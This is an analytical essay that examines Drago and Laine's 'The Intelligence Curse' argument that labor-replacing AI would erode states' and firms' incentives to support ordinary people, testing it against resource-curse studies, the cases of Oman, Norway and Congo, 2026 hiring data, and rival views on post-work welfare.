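# Objections to Drago and Laine's "The Intelligence Curse"

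## What Drago and Laine argue

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of seven essays published online in April 2025, Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do nearly all paid work, powerful states and companies will lose their main reasons to invest in ordinary people. They model this "intelligence curse" on the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse growth, government or living standards than others.

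Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine both write newsletters about AI and its politics. Drago had earlier helped gather expert recommendations on how to govern AI by 2030, and Laine had written a scenario of the coming decades, *A History of the Future*. Their argument took about four months to reach its present form. On December 28, 2024, Laine published an essay, "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", in which he argued that AI would make capital (money, and things like factories and data centers) matter more and human work matter less. At that stage, Laine worried less about poverty than about stasis. He thought a government might well pay everyone an income out of AI wealth, but that people would still lose the ability to change much.

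*The Intelligence Curse*, a January 2025 essay by Drago whose title the series later took, named the effect and added the comparison with oil states. Drago made strong assumptions there, putting the chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years above 90% and expecting the outcome to become permanent one to five years after cheap and capable AI was widely available. Drago has since marked the essay as out of date. The April series combines the two pieces, adds a chapter on firms and a long one on remedies, and softens some of the wording. For example, the January essay said that oil states leave nearly everyone poor "in most cases", which the April series changed to "in many cases".

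Drago and Laine use OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Labor-replacing AI is a stricter concept, meaning AI that does almost all the work people now earn wages for, and does it better, faster or more cheaply, so that human labor has little market value. The argument depends on labor-replacing AI and not merely AGI, because a machine might outperform people at most jobs and still leave them decent wages for a time. A rentier state is one that gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, not from taxing its people's work. Powerful actors are states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives.

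### The five premises

Drago and Laine do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. AI replaces nearly all paid labor.
2. State and company revenue then comes from AI and capital.
3. Powerful actors support people mainly because people bring them an economic return or affect who holds power.
4. People who lose their economic value also lose most of their political power.
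5. Sympathy, culture and institutions do not make up for this in the long run.

### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine begin their case that AI will replace labor with large office-based firms. Drago uses the term "pyramid replacement" for automation that moves through such a firm from the junior staff upward. In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, Drago had in mind white-collar employers with more than about 500 people. The series keeps to such firms because robots lag behind software and small businesses hire in less regular ways.

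Drago and Laine imagine that in 2030 an AI system can do any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms hire fewer graduates rather than fire everyone at once, because the system has faults and mass layoffs look bad. As better systems arrive, entry-level hiring stops. Managers then use a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the remaining juniors. Later systems take over nearly all the other roles, until only the top executives remain to direct a mass of AI agents, and at a few firms the board replaces even them. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. Competition drives every step, because firms that hold back lose to those that don't.

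Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions, skeptical leaders and high costs, among other things, could slow AI's replacement of workers. They also expect the order of replacement to vary, with software engineers at risk early and senior people who rely on prestige or relationships at risk late.

*What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (Drago, 2025), a TIME article co-written with Laine, opens with a forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A year on, the job figures fit the first stage of the pyramid model reasonably well. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported that US postings for entry-level jobs had fallen 35% in 18 months, which the research firm Revelio Labs attributed largely to AI. Postings measure hiring, where Drago and Laine expected the change to show first. But management seems to be thinning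 at the same time. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, cited a figure from the consultancy Korn Ferry that around 41% of employees say their companies trimmed management layers last year. In the pyramid model, managers are replaced only as entry-level staff disappear. Either the order is less strict than Drago and Laine described, or much of the thinning has other causes, and a survey of employees can't show which. Both figures are also far from the replacement of nearly all paid labor, which would require capable robots as well as office software.

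### From lost wages to lost power

If wages disappear, states lose the taxes they raise on them. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect states to depend on AI companies and their business customers roughly as Norway depends on oil for about 30% of its revenue, or Saudi Arabia for 75%. They treat this shift as a sign that the curse is taking hold, and it is one of the few claims in the series that anyone could check against published accounts.

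Meanwhile, AI companies would sell their systems to every other business and become "the new rentiers". Owners of land, energy, chips and robots would trade with them and with one another. Drago and Laine argue that being customers would not guarantee ordinary people any hold over the economy, because powerful actors have their own aims to spend on, such as territory, security or a colony on Mars. In the extreme case, much of the economy could run without human consumers.

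Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". They give two reasons why such actors care now. The first is a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits. A state builds schools and roads because educated, mobile people produce more that it can tax, and a Silicon Valley company does its programmers' laundry because it needs programmers. The second is that people affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening a regime credibly enough that it gives way. Drago and Laine use teaching to show why the economic return matters. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but that preference doesn't give anyone an incentive to fund the school.

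Another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, which grew out of Laine's essay, gives a fuller account of why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries. It credits incentives, but also the liberal and individualist morals that followed the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made help affordable. Drago and Laine expect AI to greatly increase wealth, affect morals in some complicated way, and break the link between a state's interests and its people's. The "mainly" in premise 3 therefore matters, because if morals contributed more to that change than incentives did, losing the incentives harms people less than Drago and Laine fear.

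Drago and Laine argue that people who lose their jobs to AI also lose political power, because they lose leverage, the ability to impose consequences on those who ignore them. Labor is most people's main source of leverage. In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, they write that leaders currently can't have an economy or a military without the people. Once AI runs the offices, the factories and the army, a strike no longer hurts the rulers. Revolt also gets harder, because Drago and Laine expect AI to let states spot nearly all major threats, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

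Premise 4 is much stronger for autocracies than for democracies, because people in a democracy can still vote after they lose their jobs. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse, and Drago wrote in January that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse".

Drago and Laine grant that sympathy, culture and institutions have a lot of inertia, and that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome. Their claim is about the long run, and they base it on history. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that values and social structures change with technology. He says almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and industrial ones then needed educated workers, efficient markets and a fair amount of freedom. Drago and Laine also point to bronze, which was so scarce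 that only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power spread out again. They argue that competition between states punishes those that resist such changes.

These examples suggest the direction of change but give almost no evidence about its speed. A welfare state could outlive its economic purpose by a hundred years and still fit a claim about "the long run", and that delay would matter a great deal to the people alive during it.

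### The support condition

One inequality captures most of this. It is shorthand for the argument and not the authors' own, since Drago and Laine write no formula:

> Support continues while **economic return + political return + sympathy > cost of support**.

We can treat each term as an amount of money. The economic return is the extra tax or profit that a powerful actor gets from a person it supports. The political return is what the actor would pay to keep that person's vote or to keep them from rebelling. Sympathy is what the actor would give while expecting nothing in return. The cost includes whatever the actor could have gained by spending the money elsewhere.

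Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state spends 10 a year on a citizen, gets 12 back in taxes, would pay 3 for political reasons and would give 1 out of kindness. The last three total 16, which is more than the 10 it spends, so support continues. Without the taxes, the total is 4, well short of 10.

Drago and Laine expect the economic return to fall to about zero and the political return to shrink as well, most of all where there are no real elections. They don't predict that sympathy will disappear, but they think it is too weak to rely on alone and that nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power. They are less definite about cost. They concede that abundance could leave people alive and materially well-off even after a large loss of power, but a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind states that don't.

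Much depends on that last term. Suppose AI cut the cost of a decent life from 10 to 1, and the political return had dropped from 3 to 1. The state in the example would still pay to support a citizen with no job and hardly any leverage. So people could be comfortable even if all of Drago and Laine's premises about work and revenue were true. But they might not be secure, because a small rise in the cost or a small fall in the political return could end the support.

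### A default and three remedies

Drago and Laine describe the curse as the default, what happens if nobody changes the incentives. In the introduction to *The Intelligence Curse* they write that "we reject the view that this path is inevitable", though much of the series reads like a prediction, full of "will" and "won't". They expect AI progress to speed up gradually rather than in a sudden leap, with robotics holding back change in the physical world and several rival powers having the technology. Their argument doesn't depend on AI disobeying its owners, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants will serve the owner's incentives, whatever those are.

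Drago and Laine's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where the wealth reaches everyone but people without capital can no longer rise or change much beyond their own circle. In a worse case the owners of AI become a permanent aristocracy, and in the worst humanity dies out. Drago and Laine count even the best case as a serious loss. People in it live well, so the curse has not lowered living standards, but children's place in that world depends on what their parents owned.

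Drago and Laine propose three remedies in the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on breaking the curse: avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means building defenses against AI-enabled disasters such as engineered pandemics, partly because fear of such disasters would push governments to centralize control of AI. Diffusing means spreading AI widely, first as tools that make workers more productive and later as agents that each answer to one person and earn that person an income. Democratizing means strengthening institutions through measures like campaign finance reform and faster courts, with a public fund that could pay citizens a share of the profits of automated companies. Drago and Laine think institutional fixes alone "won't be stable" while incentives work against them, so they put great emphasis on keeping people economically useful. They admit that this usefulness can't last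 forever, and hope mainly for a few more years in which people can acquire a stake in the AI economy.

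## Whether oil states are good evidence about AI

No country has yet had labor-replacing AI, so Drago and Laine take their evidence about how rulers treat people they don't need from countries that depend on oil and minerals. They compare the Democratic Republic of Congo with Norway. Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit good government for the difference.

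One reader of the series objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the pair to prove anything about institutions or oil money. That seems right, because Congo has had long wars, and the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote attributes the country's poverty to conflict, upheaval and authoritarian rule. Its unmined minerals also can't fund the government, though mining supplies about a third of state revenue.

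Drago replied by citing older research on how a state's source of income shapes it. In 1997 the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that countries that depend on the same export end up with similar states, because the way a government raises money affects whom it can hire, what it can subsidize and how far it can direct private interests. Karl made an exception for countries that had built a strong state before the export arrived, which fits Norway. The same year, Miguel Centeno described how 19th-century Peru lived on sales of guano (bird droppings used as fertilizer), abolished other taxes and put off building a modern tax system.

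Karl and Centeno give a plausible mechanism, but it explains why states are weak better than why they neglect their people. One of the taxes that Peru dropped was regressive, so ending it presumably helped the poor. Determining whether resource money usually harms people requires comparing many countries.

### What the statistics show

The phrase "resource curse" covers separate claims about growth, living standards and democracy, and the evidence that natural resources slow growth is thin. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (2016) surveys 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the papers find that resources slow growth, 40% find no effect and 20% find that resources speed it up. Overall support for a curse is weak after adjusting for differences in method and publication bias. *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017) pools 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and finds mild harm only in developing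 countries, with no harm where institutions are best.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a country's resources. Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 of oil per person, but the rest of the economy produces $4,000 per person in one and $49,000 in the other. Oil makes up 20% of the first economy and 2% of the second, so the first looks far more dependent even though both produce the same amount of oil per person. A war that wrecks farms and factories can also make a country look more dependent by raising oil's share of the economy. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from a New York University research institute, describes work by the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions cause dependence. They find that abundant resources go with faster growth and better institutions. Viguié (2026),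 in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, also calls dependence a misleading measure, and finds no robust effect on growth when comparing countries that produce the minerals needed for clean energy.

States can come to depend on minerals because the rest of their economy has collapsed, whereas labor-replacing AI would make states dependent by taking over the rest of the economy's work. The poor record of mineral-dependent countries may therefore be weak evidence about countries that depend on AI.

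Drago and Laine's claim is mostly about investment in people, so living standards are the closest test of it, and some of the best evidence on living standards goes against the claim. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, followed countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Their GDP per head rose and stayed higher in the long term, education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions suffered. Eibl and Hertog (2023) report in *From Rents to Welfare* that most studies find resource money worsens health and schooling. Most of those studies, however, adjust for GDP per head. Because oil itself raises GDP, this adjustment compares oil states with countries that got equally rich in other ways, which makes the oil states look worse than they should. A few studies adjust only for conditions before the oil arrived, and they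 find that oil helps.

The best-supported part of the resource curse is the claim that resource wealth harms democracy, though researchers disputed it for a long time. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) built a dataset going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, to rule out lasting differences between countries as an explanation. Among 53 resource-reliant countries, higher resource income was associated with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

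Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that this comparison has no control group. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized further and faster. Andersen and Ross also noted that for most of those two centuries governments had little oil money to spend. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

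From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate if the cutoff is $500. The estimated effect of oil on democracy scores depends on the year chosen for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point scale by 1 point over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross think their models understate the effect on autocracies, because other studies show that oil keeps autocracies in place and has no average effect on democracies. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) pooled the existing research and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, though it varied a lot between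 regions.

This history supports Drago and Laine's mechanism, since oil began to protect autocrats only when they collected the money themselves. But the mechanism may not apply to AI, whose profits go first to companies. If governments fail to tax those companies heavily, the closer parallel is the period before 1970, when oil did no visible harm to democracy. That parallel is loose, because the oil companies were mostly foreign, while an AI company might be the most powerful lobbyist in its own country.

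### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and the threat of revolt

Autocrats with the same income can spend it very differently. Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each of them for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94%. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, a drop of 59%. Drago and Laine quote these figures correctly. Eibl and Hertog label the figures for Equatorial Guinea "infant mortality", and if those figures leave out older children, the gap in 2010 was even wider.

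It took more than oil to get clinics built in Oman. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found the oil in the mid-1960s, put 75% of the 1968 budget into defense, 1.3% into health and 0.8% into education. He believed schooling bred rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned Marxist and aimed to take the whole country. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos seized power with British backing, and the number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Omanis had not become more profitable to the state, but in terms of the support condition, the political return had risen, because Qaboos was now willing to spend a good deal to keep them from joining the rebels.

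British advisers had pressed for the same change, so Oman could be a special case. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 onward. They counted a state as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 a year per person in oil rents, and as threatened if a mass movement posed a substantial danger to the regime. They compared each threatened state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path until the threat appeared.

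Over the next 15 years, oil states facing a movement that wanted to take over the central government developed more equal access to health care and education than those without one, and their secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher. Separatist revolts brought no consistent improvement, and neither did revolts in countries without much oil, where governments were less able to afford both soldiers and schools. The result seems to depend on left-wing movements, perhaps because they are the ones that demand redistribution.

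Drago and Laine also quote Eibl and Hertog to explain why oil rulers neglect their people. But in that passage, Eibl and Hertog describe what they expected before running any tests. They say they did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than states without oil, so their results support the claim about revolt much more than the claim about neglect.

Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt pushed Gulf rulers toward welfare, but give three reasons not to rely on that fear under AI. The incentive to neglect people remains even when rulers provide welfare. A regime that has made concessions can return to repression. And AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt altogether.

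The prediction about a return to repression fits Oman badly. Its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programs are hard to reverse, partly because opponents can rally people against cuts. Oman's rulers also kept the schools open even though, by the mid-1970s, they had a large and efficient army that could crush a revolt.

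Surveillance is a more serious worry because it would weaken this protection too, by letting police break up opposition to cuts before it meets. But that is a forecast about AI, and we can't confirm it from the history of oil states. If rulers still fear revolt, small payments may not be enough. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it.

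### Norway and other rich democracies

Drago and Laine base their claim that democracies can escape the curse on a study of 12 countries, *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019). Masi and Ricciuti compared each country's level of democracy after an oil shock with a synthetic control built from countries without one. In most cases oil had a negative effect on democracy in the long run, but it did no harm in countries that were already highly democratic. Drago and Laine write that most states "became less democratic" after finding oil, which is a little too strong because a country can fall behind its comparison group while still growing more democratic, as oil states on average did after the mid-1970s.

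A sample of 12 can't include many established democracies. Still, the result agrees with the studies that find no average effect of oil on democracies. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* suggests that the protection comes more from a broader set of economic and political institutions than from whether a country was already a democracy. Courts and an honest civil service may matter as much as elections. Either way, the oil record gives little reason to expect political decline in countries like Denmark or Canada, which considerably narrows Drago and Laine's argument.

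Drago and Laine answer that Norway's path is hard to copy. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and active media. Few states can match that, and they add that 2024 was the 19th year in a row that freedom declined worldwide. This is a good answer for a poor autocracy that hopes to follow Norway, but a weak one for Denmark or Canada, which already have most of what Norway had.

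A better reply is that oil never made Norwegians redundant. It supplies about 30% of state revenue, and most of the rest comes from workers and firms, so the state still has an economic reason to fund schools and hospitals. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall, but much weaker evidence about what a democracy would do, or whether it would stay one, if hardly anyone's work were worth taxing.

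### How AI differs from oil

Unlike an oil field, an AI model loses value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, so AI companies may have to spend most of what they earn on keeping up with competitors. In that case their rents might not last, and Drago and Laine would be wrong to call AI labs "the new rentiers".

Competition would make AI cheaper, but that would be little comfort to people who had lost their jobs, and cheaper AI replaces workers sooner. Much of the gain could go to the owners of land, energy and chips, and governments might have less profit to tax. Cheaper goods would help by lowering the cost of supporting people, but none of this would restore the economic return that a state gets from them.

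Another difference is that many failed oil states were poor before the oil arrived. The government of Equatorial Guinea could neglect its people by not building schools. A rich state would have to close existing schools and stop pensions that people have planned their lives around, which would probably provoke far more resistance. Oman's experience supports this, since its welfare system outlasted the threat that created it. Drago has cited a case against this view. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit, which lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, and Congress then let the expansion lapse. But the expansion was new and temporary, so its end is weak evidence about what would happen to pensions.

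Drago and Laine's comparison of AI to oil is limited to incentives, which they think would be worse under AI. Oil runs out or loses its buyers, which gives oil states a reason to prepare for a time when they will need their people's work. Saudi Arabia, for example, plans to diversify its economy through Vision 2030, and Drago and Laine link that plan to the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women. AI does not run out, so a state funded by it would have much less reason to prepare. Rulers of oil states also need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, while labor-replacing AI could do all of that work.

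If AI becomes as capable as Drago and Laine assume, both points are sound. But each way AI is worse than oil also makes oil states poorer evidence about AI. Even Equatorial Guinea's ruler depends on human soldiers. The oil record can support the direction of the argument, mainly for autocracies, but the claim that AI would have a stronger effect than oil rests on reasoning about a situation no country has been in.

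### The revenue warning sign

Drago and Laine's warning sign is a state revenue mix that looks more like an oil state's than like the OECD average. Both Norway and Congo would meet that description. Yet Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and Congo is one of the five poorest countries. The sign shows that a state depends on a source of money, but states with that dependence can treat their citizens very well or very badly.

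The alarm could also mislead in other ways. Taxing AI companies heavily to pay for a basic income would set it off, even though the government was doing what its citizens needed. And it might never go off for a government that raised its AI money through taxes on energy or land, however little that government depended on its people's work.

The revenue share would be more useful alongside measures of what the state does with the money. Eibl and Hertog's measures of access to health care and schooling would clearly distinguish Norway from Congo, although school enrollment may become harder to interpret when fewer people study to get a job.

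## Whether people without wages would still be supported

Norway taxes its workers as well as its oil, so its example isn't evidence of how a state would treat people whose work has lost its value. Drago and Laine could be wrong either because people might keep earning wages or because people might live well without them.

### Comparative advantage and human teachers

Comparative advantage is the standard economic reason to expect people to keep their jobs. Even if AI does every task better than people, it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. But this keeps wages up only while AI is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can earn a firm $100 in drug design, or do some bookkeeping that a person could also do. The firm will pay a person $40 for the bookkeeping, because using the computer would mean giving up $100 in drug design. If chips become so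 plentiful that an extra hour of computing costs 50 cents, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for the same bookkeeping.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Machines take over all the work that growth depends on. People may keep some inessential work, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed without ensuring that they earn enough to live on, because computing can keep getting cheaper.

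Another objection is that people will always want some services from other people. Drago and Laine reply that nobody would have a reason to fund the schools that employ teachers, and they extend this point to anything people buy with spare income. The reply works for public schools if states educate children only for the taxes they will later pay. But parents with money from shares or a basic income could hire a teacher themselves, and the teacher could spend that money on a human cook. The teacher's job depends on whether parents have income other than wages, and Drago and Laine simply assume that they don't.

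To support their wage forecast, Drago and Laine cite modeling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, every product requires many tasks, and a shortage of any one holds up the rest. As long as only people can do some of the tasks, people are the bottleneck, so better machines make their work more valuable. Past a certain level of automation, people are no longer scarce, many must compete with machines at tasks the machines can do, and wages collapse. Korinek argued in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck. In another version of the model, machines never learn to do a small share of tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. A lasting collapse therefore requires automation of nearly everything, which Drago and Laine's definition of labor-replacing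 AI assumes.

Drago and Laine also quote Barnett (2025), who guessed in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence by 2045, and 2 in 3 by 2125. Barnett gave several ways this could happen. AI could add so many workers that the capital to equip them runs short. Owners of land and other fixed resources could take a growing share of output, as they did before industrialization. Machines can also work for less than it costs to feed a person.

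Those forecasts date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover decades. Scenarios for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they would have. A state in that position would still have plenty of workers to tax.

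### Entry-level hiring in 2026

So far AI seems to affect who gets hired more than what people earn. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for human tasks. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms or adjusted for rising interest rates.

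Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the effect is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also cites research suggesting that some of the losses come from a broad hiring slowdown, which would hurt newcomers with or without AI.

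A gap like this can open without any fall in jobs. If young people's employment in exposed occupations stayed at 100 while their employment elsewhere rose from 100 to 115, the exposed group would be 13% behind. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports something similar in the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey. Young people in exposed jobs fell behind in relative terms, but their number hardly changed.

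Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to examine recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when it is usually highest. It did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change this result. The finding is compatible with the payroll gap, because graduates who can't get into exposed occupations may take other work. Drago and Laine's argument depends on people running out of other work, which most recent graduates so far don't seem to have done.

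### Sympathy and the falling cost of help

If wages collapse, support has to come from sympathy and whatever political benefit there still is in providing it. Readers of Drago's January essay thought it too cynical about sympathy. One pointed out that you can't generally pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no taxes and doesn't vote, and that most legislators would refuse even if they faced no consequences. Another replied that distance makes harm easier to accept, since most people would rather buy a $5 T-shirt that an underpaid child made overseas than a $100 one made locally. Both seem right to me, but cutting benefits is more like buying the cheaper T-shirt, because the harm happens at a distance from the people who choose it.

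Another reader argued that AI could make help so cheap that a few caring rich people would be enough, and compared them to vegans, who care about animals without gaining power from it. The comparison is less reassuring than the reader intended, because vegans haven't ended factory farming. But to end it, they would have to change what other people eat, while rich donors could help people using only their own money.

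Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 20 on supporting people. If output grows tenfold to 1,000 and the same support costs 20, its share of output falls from 20% to 2%. People who own a tenth of the economy could then pay the whole bill with a fifth of their income. This weakens Drago and Laine's argument considerably. They give good reasons to think the motives for supporting people will shrink, but people could still be fine if the cost of support, as a share of output, shrinks faster.

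The example depends on prices, though. If half of the original bill pays for things that AI companies also want, such as land and energy, and their prices rise tenfold along with output, support costs 110, or 11% of output. Timing matters too. Drago and Laine cite modeling in which growth fast enough to fund a widespread basic income arrives only with general-purpose robots, and office workers could lose their jobs well before that, while governments are short of money. They also reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that geopolitical tensions have risen recently even though the world has never been richer.

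People in countries without much AI industry are in a worse position, because their governments may have little of the new wealth to tax. In the December 2024 essay also published as *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before the gift equalled $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take eight years if the wealth doubled every six months, or nearly four centuries if it grew 3% a year.

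The blogger Scott Alexander answered Laine's essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let even the poor live like kings, and focuses on Laine's fear of permanent inequality. He gives eight reasons to doubt that inequality would be permanent, and admits that several are science fiction, such as plutocrats competing to attract settlers to their own planets. The most down-to-earth reason, which he considers "pretty likely", is that governments will step in. Voters who tolerate large fortunes today, when capitalism drives growth, may feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A wealth tax could then make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. If fortunes grew 5% a year and the economy 8%, their share would halve in about 25 years.

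This depends on a government that still answers to voters, and Alexander mentions keeping it democratic as one possible goal. But Alexander's first priority for anyone worried about permanent inequality is to understand OpenAI's plan to drop its cap on investors' profits, and probably to push AI companies back toward such a cap. To protect democratic control, Alexander tentatively suggests getting the White House to ask AI companies to make their systems obey the US government over the company when the two conflict, which would protect voters from the companies but not from the government.

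### "Life after work"

The fullest case that people would prosper without wages comes from Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI and wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) contradict Drago and Laine's conclusion, though without naming their essays. Like Drago and Laine, who quote Barnett's wage forecast, they think full automation would probably make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. But they expect most people to become much better off anyway, through investments, rent and government payments.

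Barnett and colleagues cite child labor as a historical precedent. Farm children once started helping at about five because their families couldn't afford to let them play. Machines then made families rich enough to manage without their children's wages, and societies set up mass schooling and widely outlawed child labor. Barnett and colleagues think future societies may come to see all human labor as superfluous or even inhumane. But those children had working parents, and schooling made them more productive adults, so the state had an economic reason to pay for it. Drago and Laine could use the same history as an example of their own theory.

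The growth of social spending is better evidence. Across developed countries, it rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. Much of this money goes to elderly and disabled people, most of whom will never repay it in taxes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states support people mainly for an economic return. Drago and Laine can answer that pensioners vote and that workers expect to grow old, but then votes and shared expectations explain much of what they attribute to economic value.

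Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens can get most welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and retirement at 50. Barnett and colleagues argue that with AI as the workforce, everyone could live like a Qatari citizen. The example shows that people can live very well on work they don't do. It also shows that doing nearly all the work doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth, which counts against Drago and Laine's view that labor is most people's main source of leverage. But Qatar decides who counts as a citizen, and the comparison doesn't explain why the owners of AI would treat everyone else as fellow citizens.

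Most families own some assets, and Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement once the economy booms. That depends on how much the assets grow. If $20,000 in savings grew tenfold and then earned 5% a year, it would bring in $10,000 a year, enough for a comfortable retirement only if living costs fell a lot. People would also have to keep their assets. *Dos Capital* raises the possibility that AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but they consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, because they expect welfare to grow.

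They don't expect the rich to block that welfare. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and they point out that rich countries already have progressive income taxes and large welfare programs, which the rich would have abolished if they could. This is a good argument that money doesn't control politics today, but it is weaker as a forecast, because everyone else's leverage may be restraining the rich today, and full automation would remove much of that leverage.

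Finally, Barnett and colleagues calculate what the United States could afford if GDP grew tenfold, an assumption they call "very conservative", and tax revenue rose in proportion. They find that the government could fix Social Security's funding, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. For roughly 265 million adults, that comes to about $40 trillion a year, or 13% of an economy ten times the size of today's $30 trillion one. Many rich countries already spend a larger share on social programs.

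The assumption that revenue keeps pace with GDP is harder to defend. Governments now raise much of their money from taxes on work, so if wages collapsed, they would have to tax AI companies and other owners of capital far more heavily, just when those owners were richer than ever. A government might not be able to collect the money, even though the calculation shows that it could exist.

### Leicht on how long support would last

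Anton Leicht's *AI & Jobs* answers Mechanize directly. Leicht writes about AI policy and reviewed early drafts of Drago and Laine's essays, but gives sympathy and habit more weight than they do. He describes three views of what sustains welfare. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy depend on hard leverage, so they disappear when people can no longer strike or revolt. A basic income wouldn't restore that leverage, because whoever pays it could keep the money and spend it themselves. On the "deep utopia" view, which Leicht attributes to Mechanize, people want to look after one another and only scarcity holds them back. Leicht's own "thick veneer" view is that values and institutions last for a while, but not forever, after the leverage behind them is gone.

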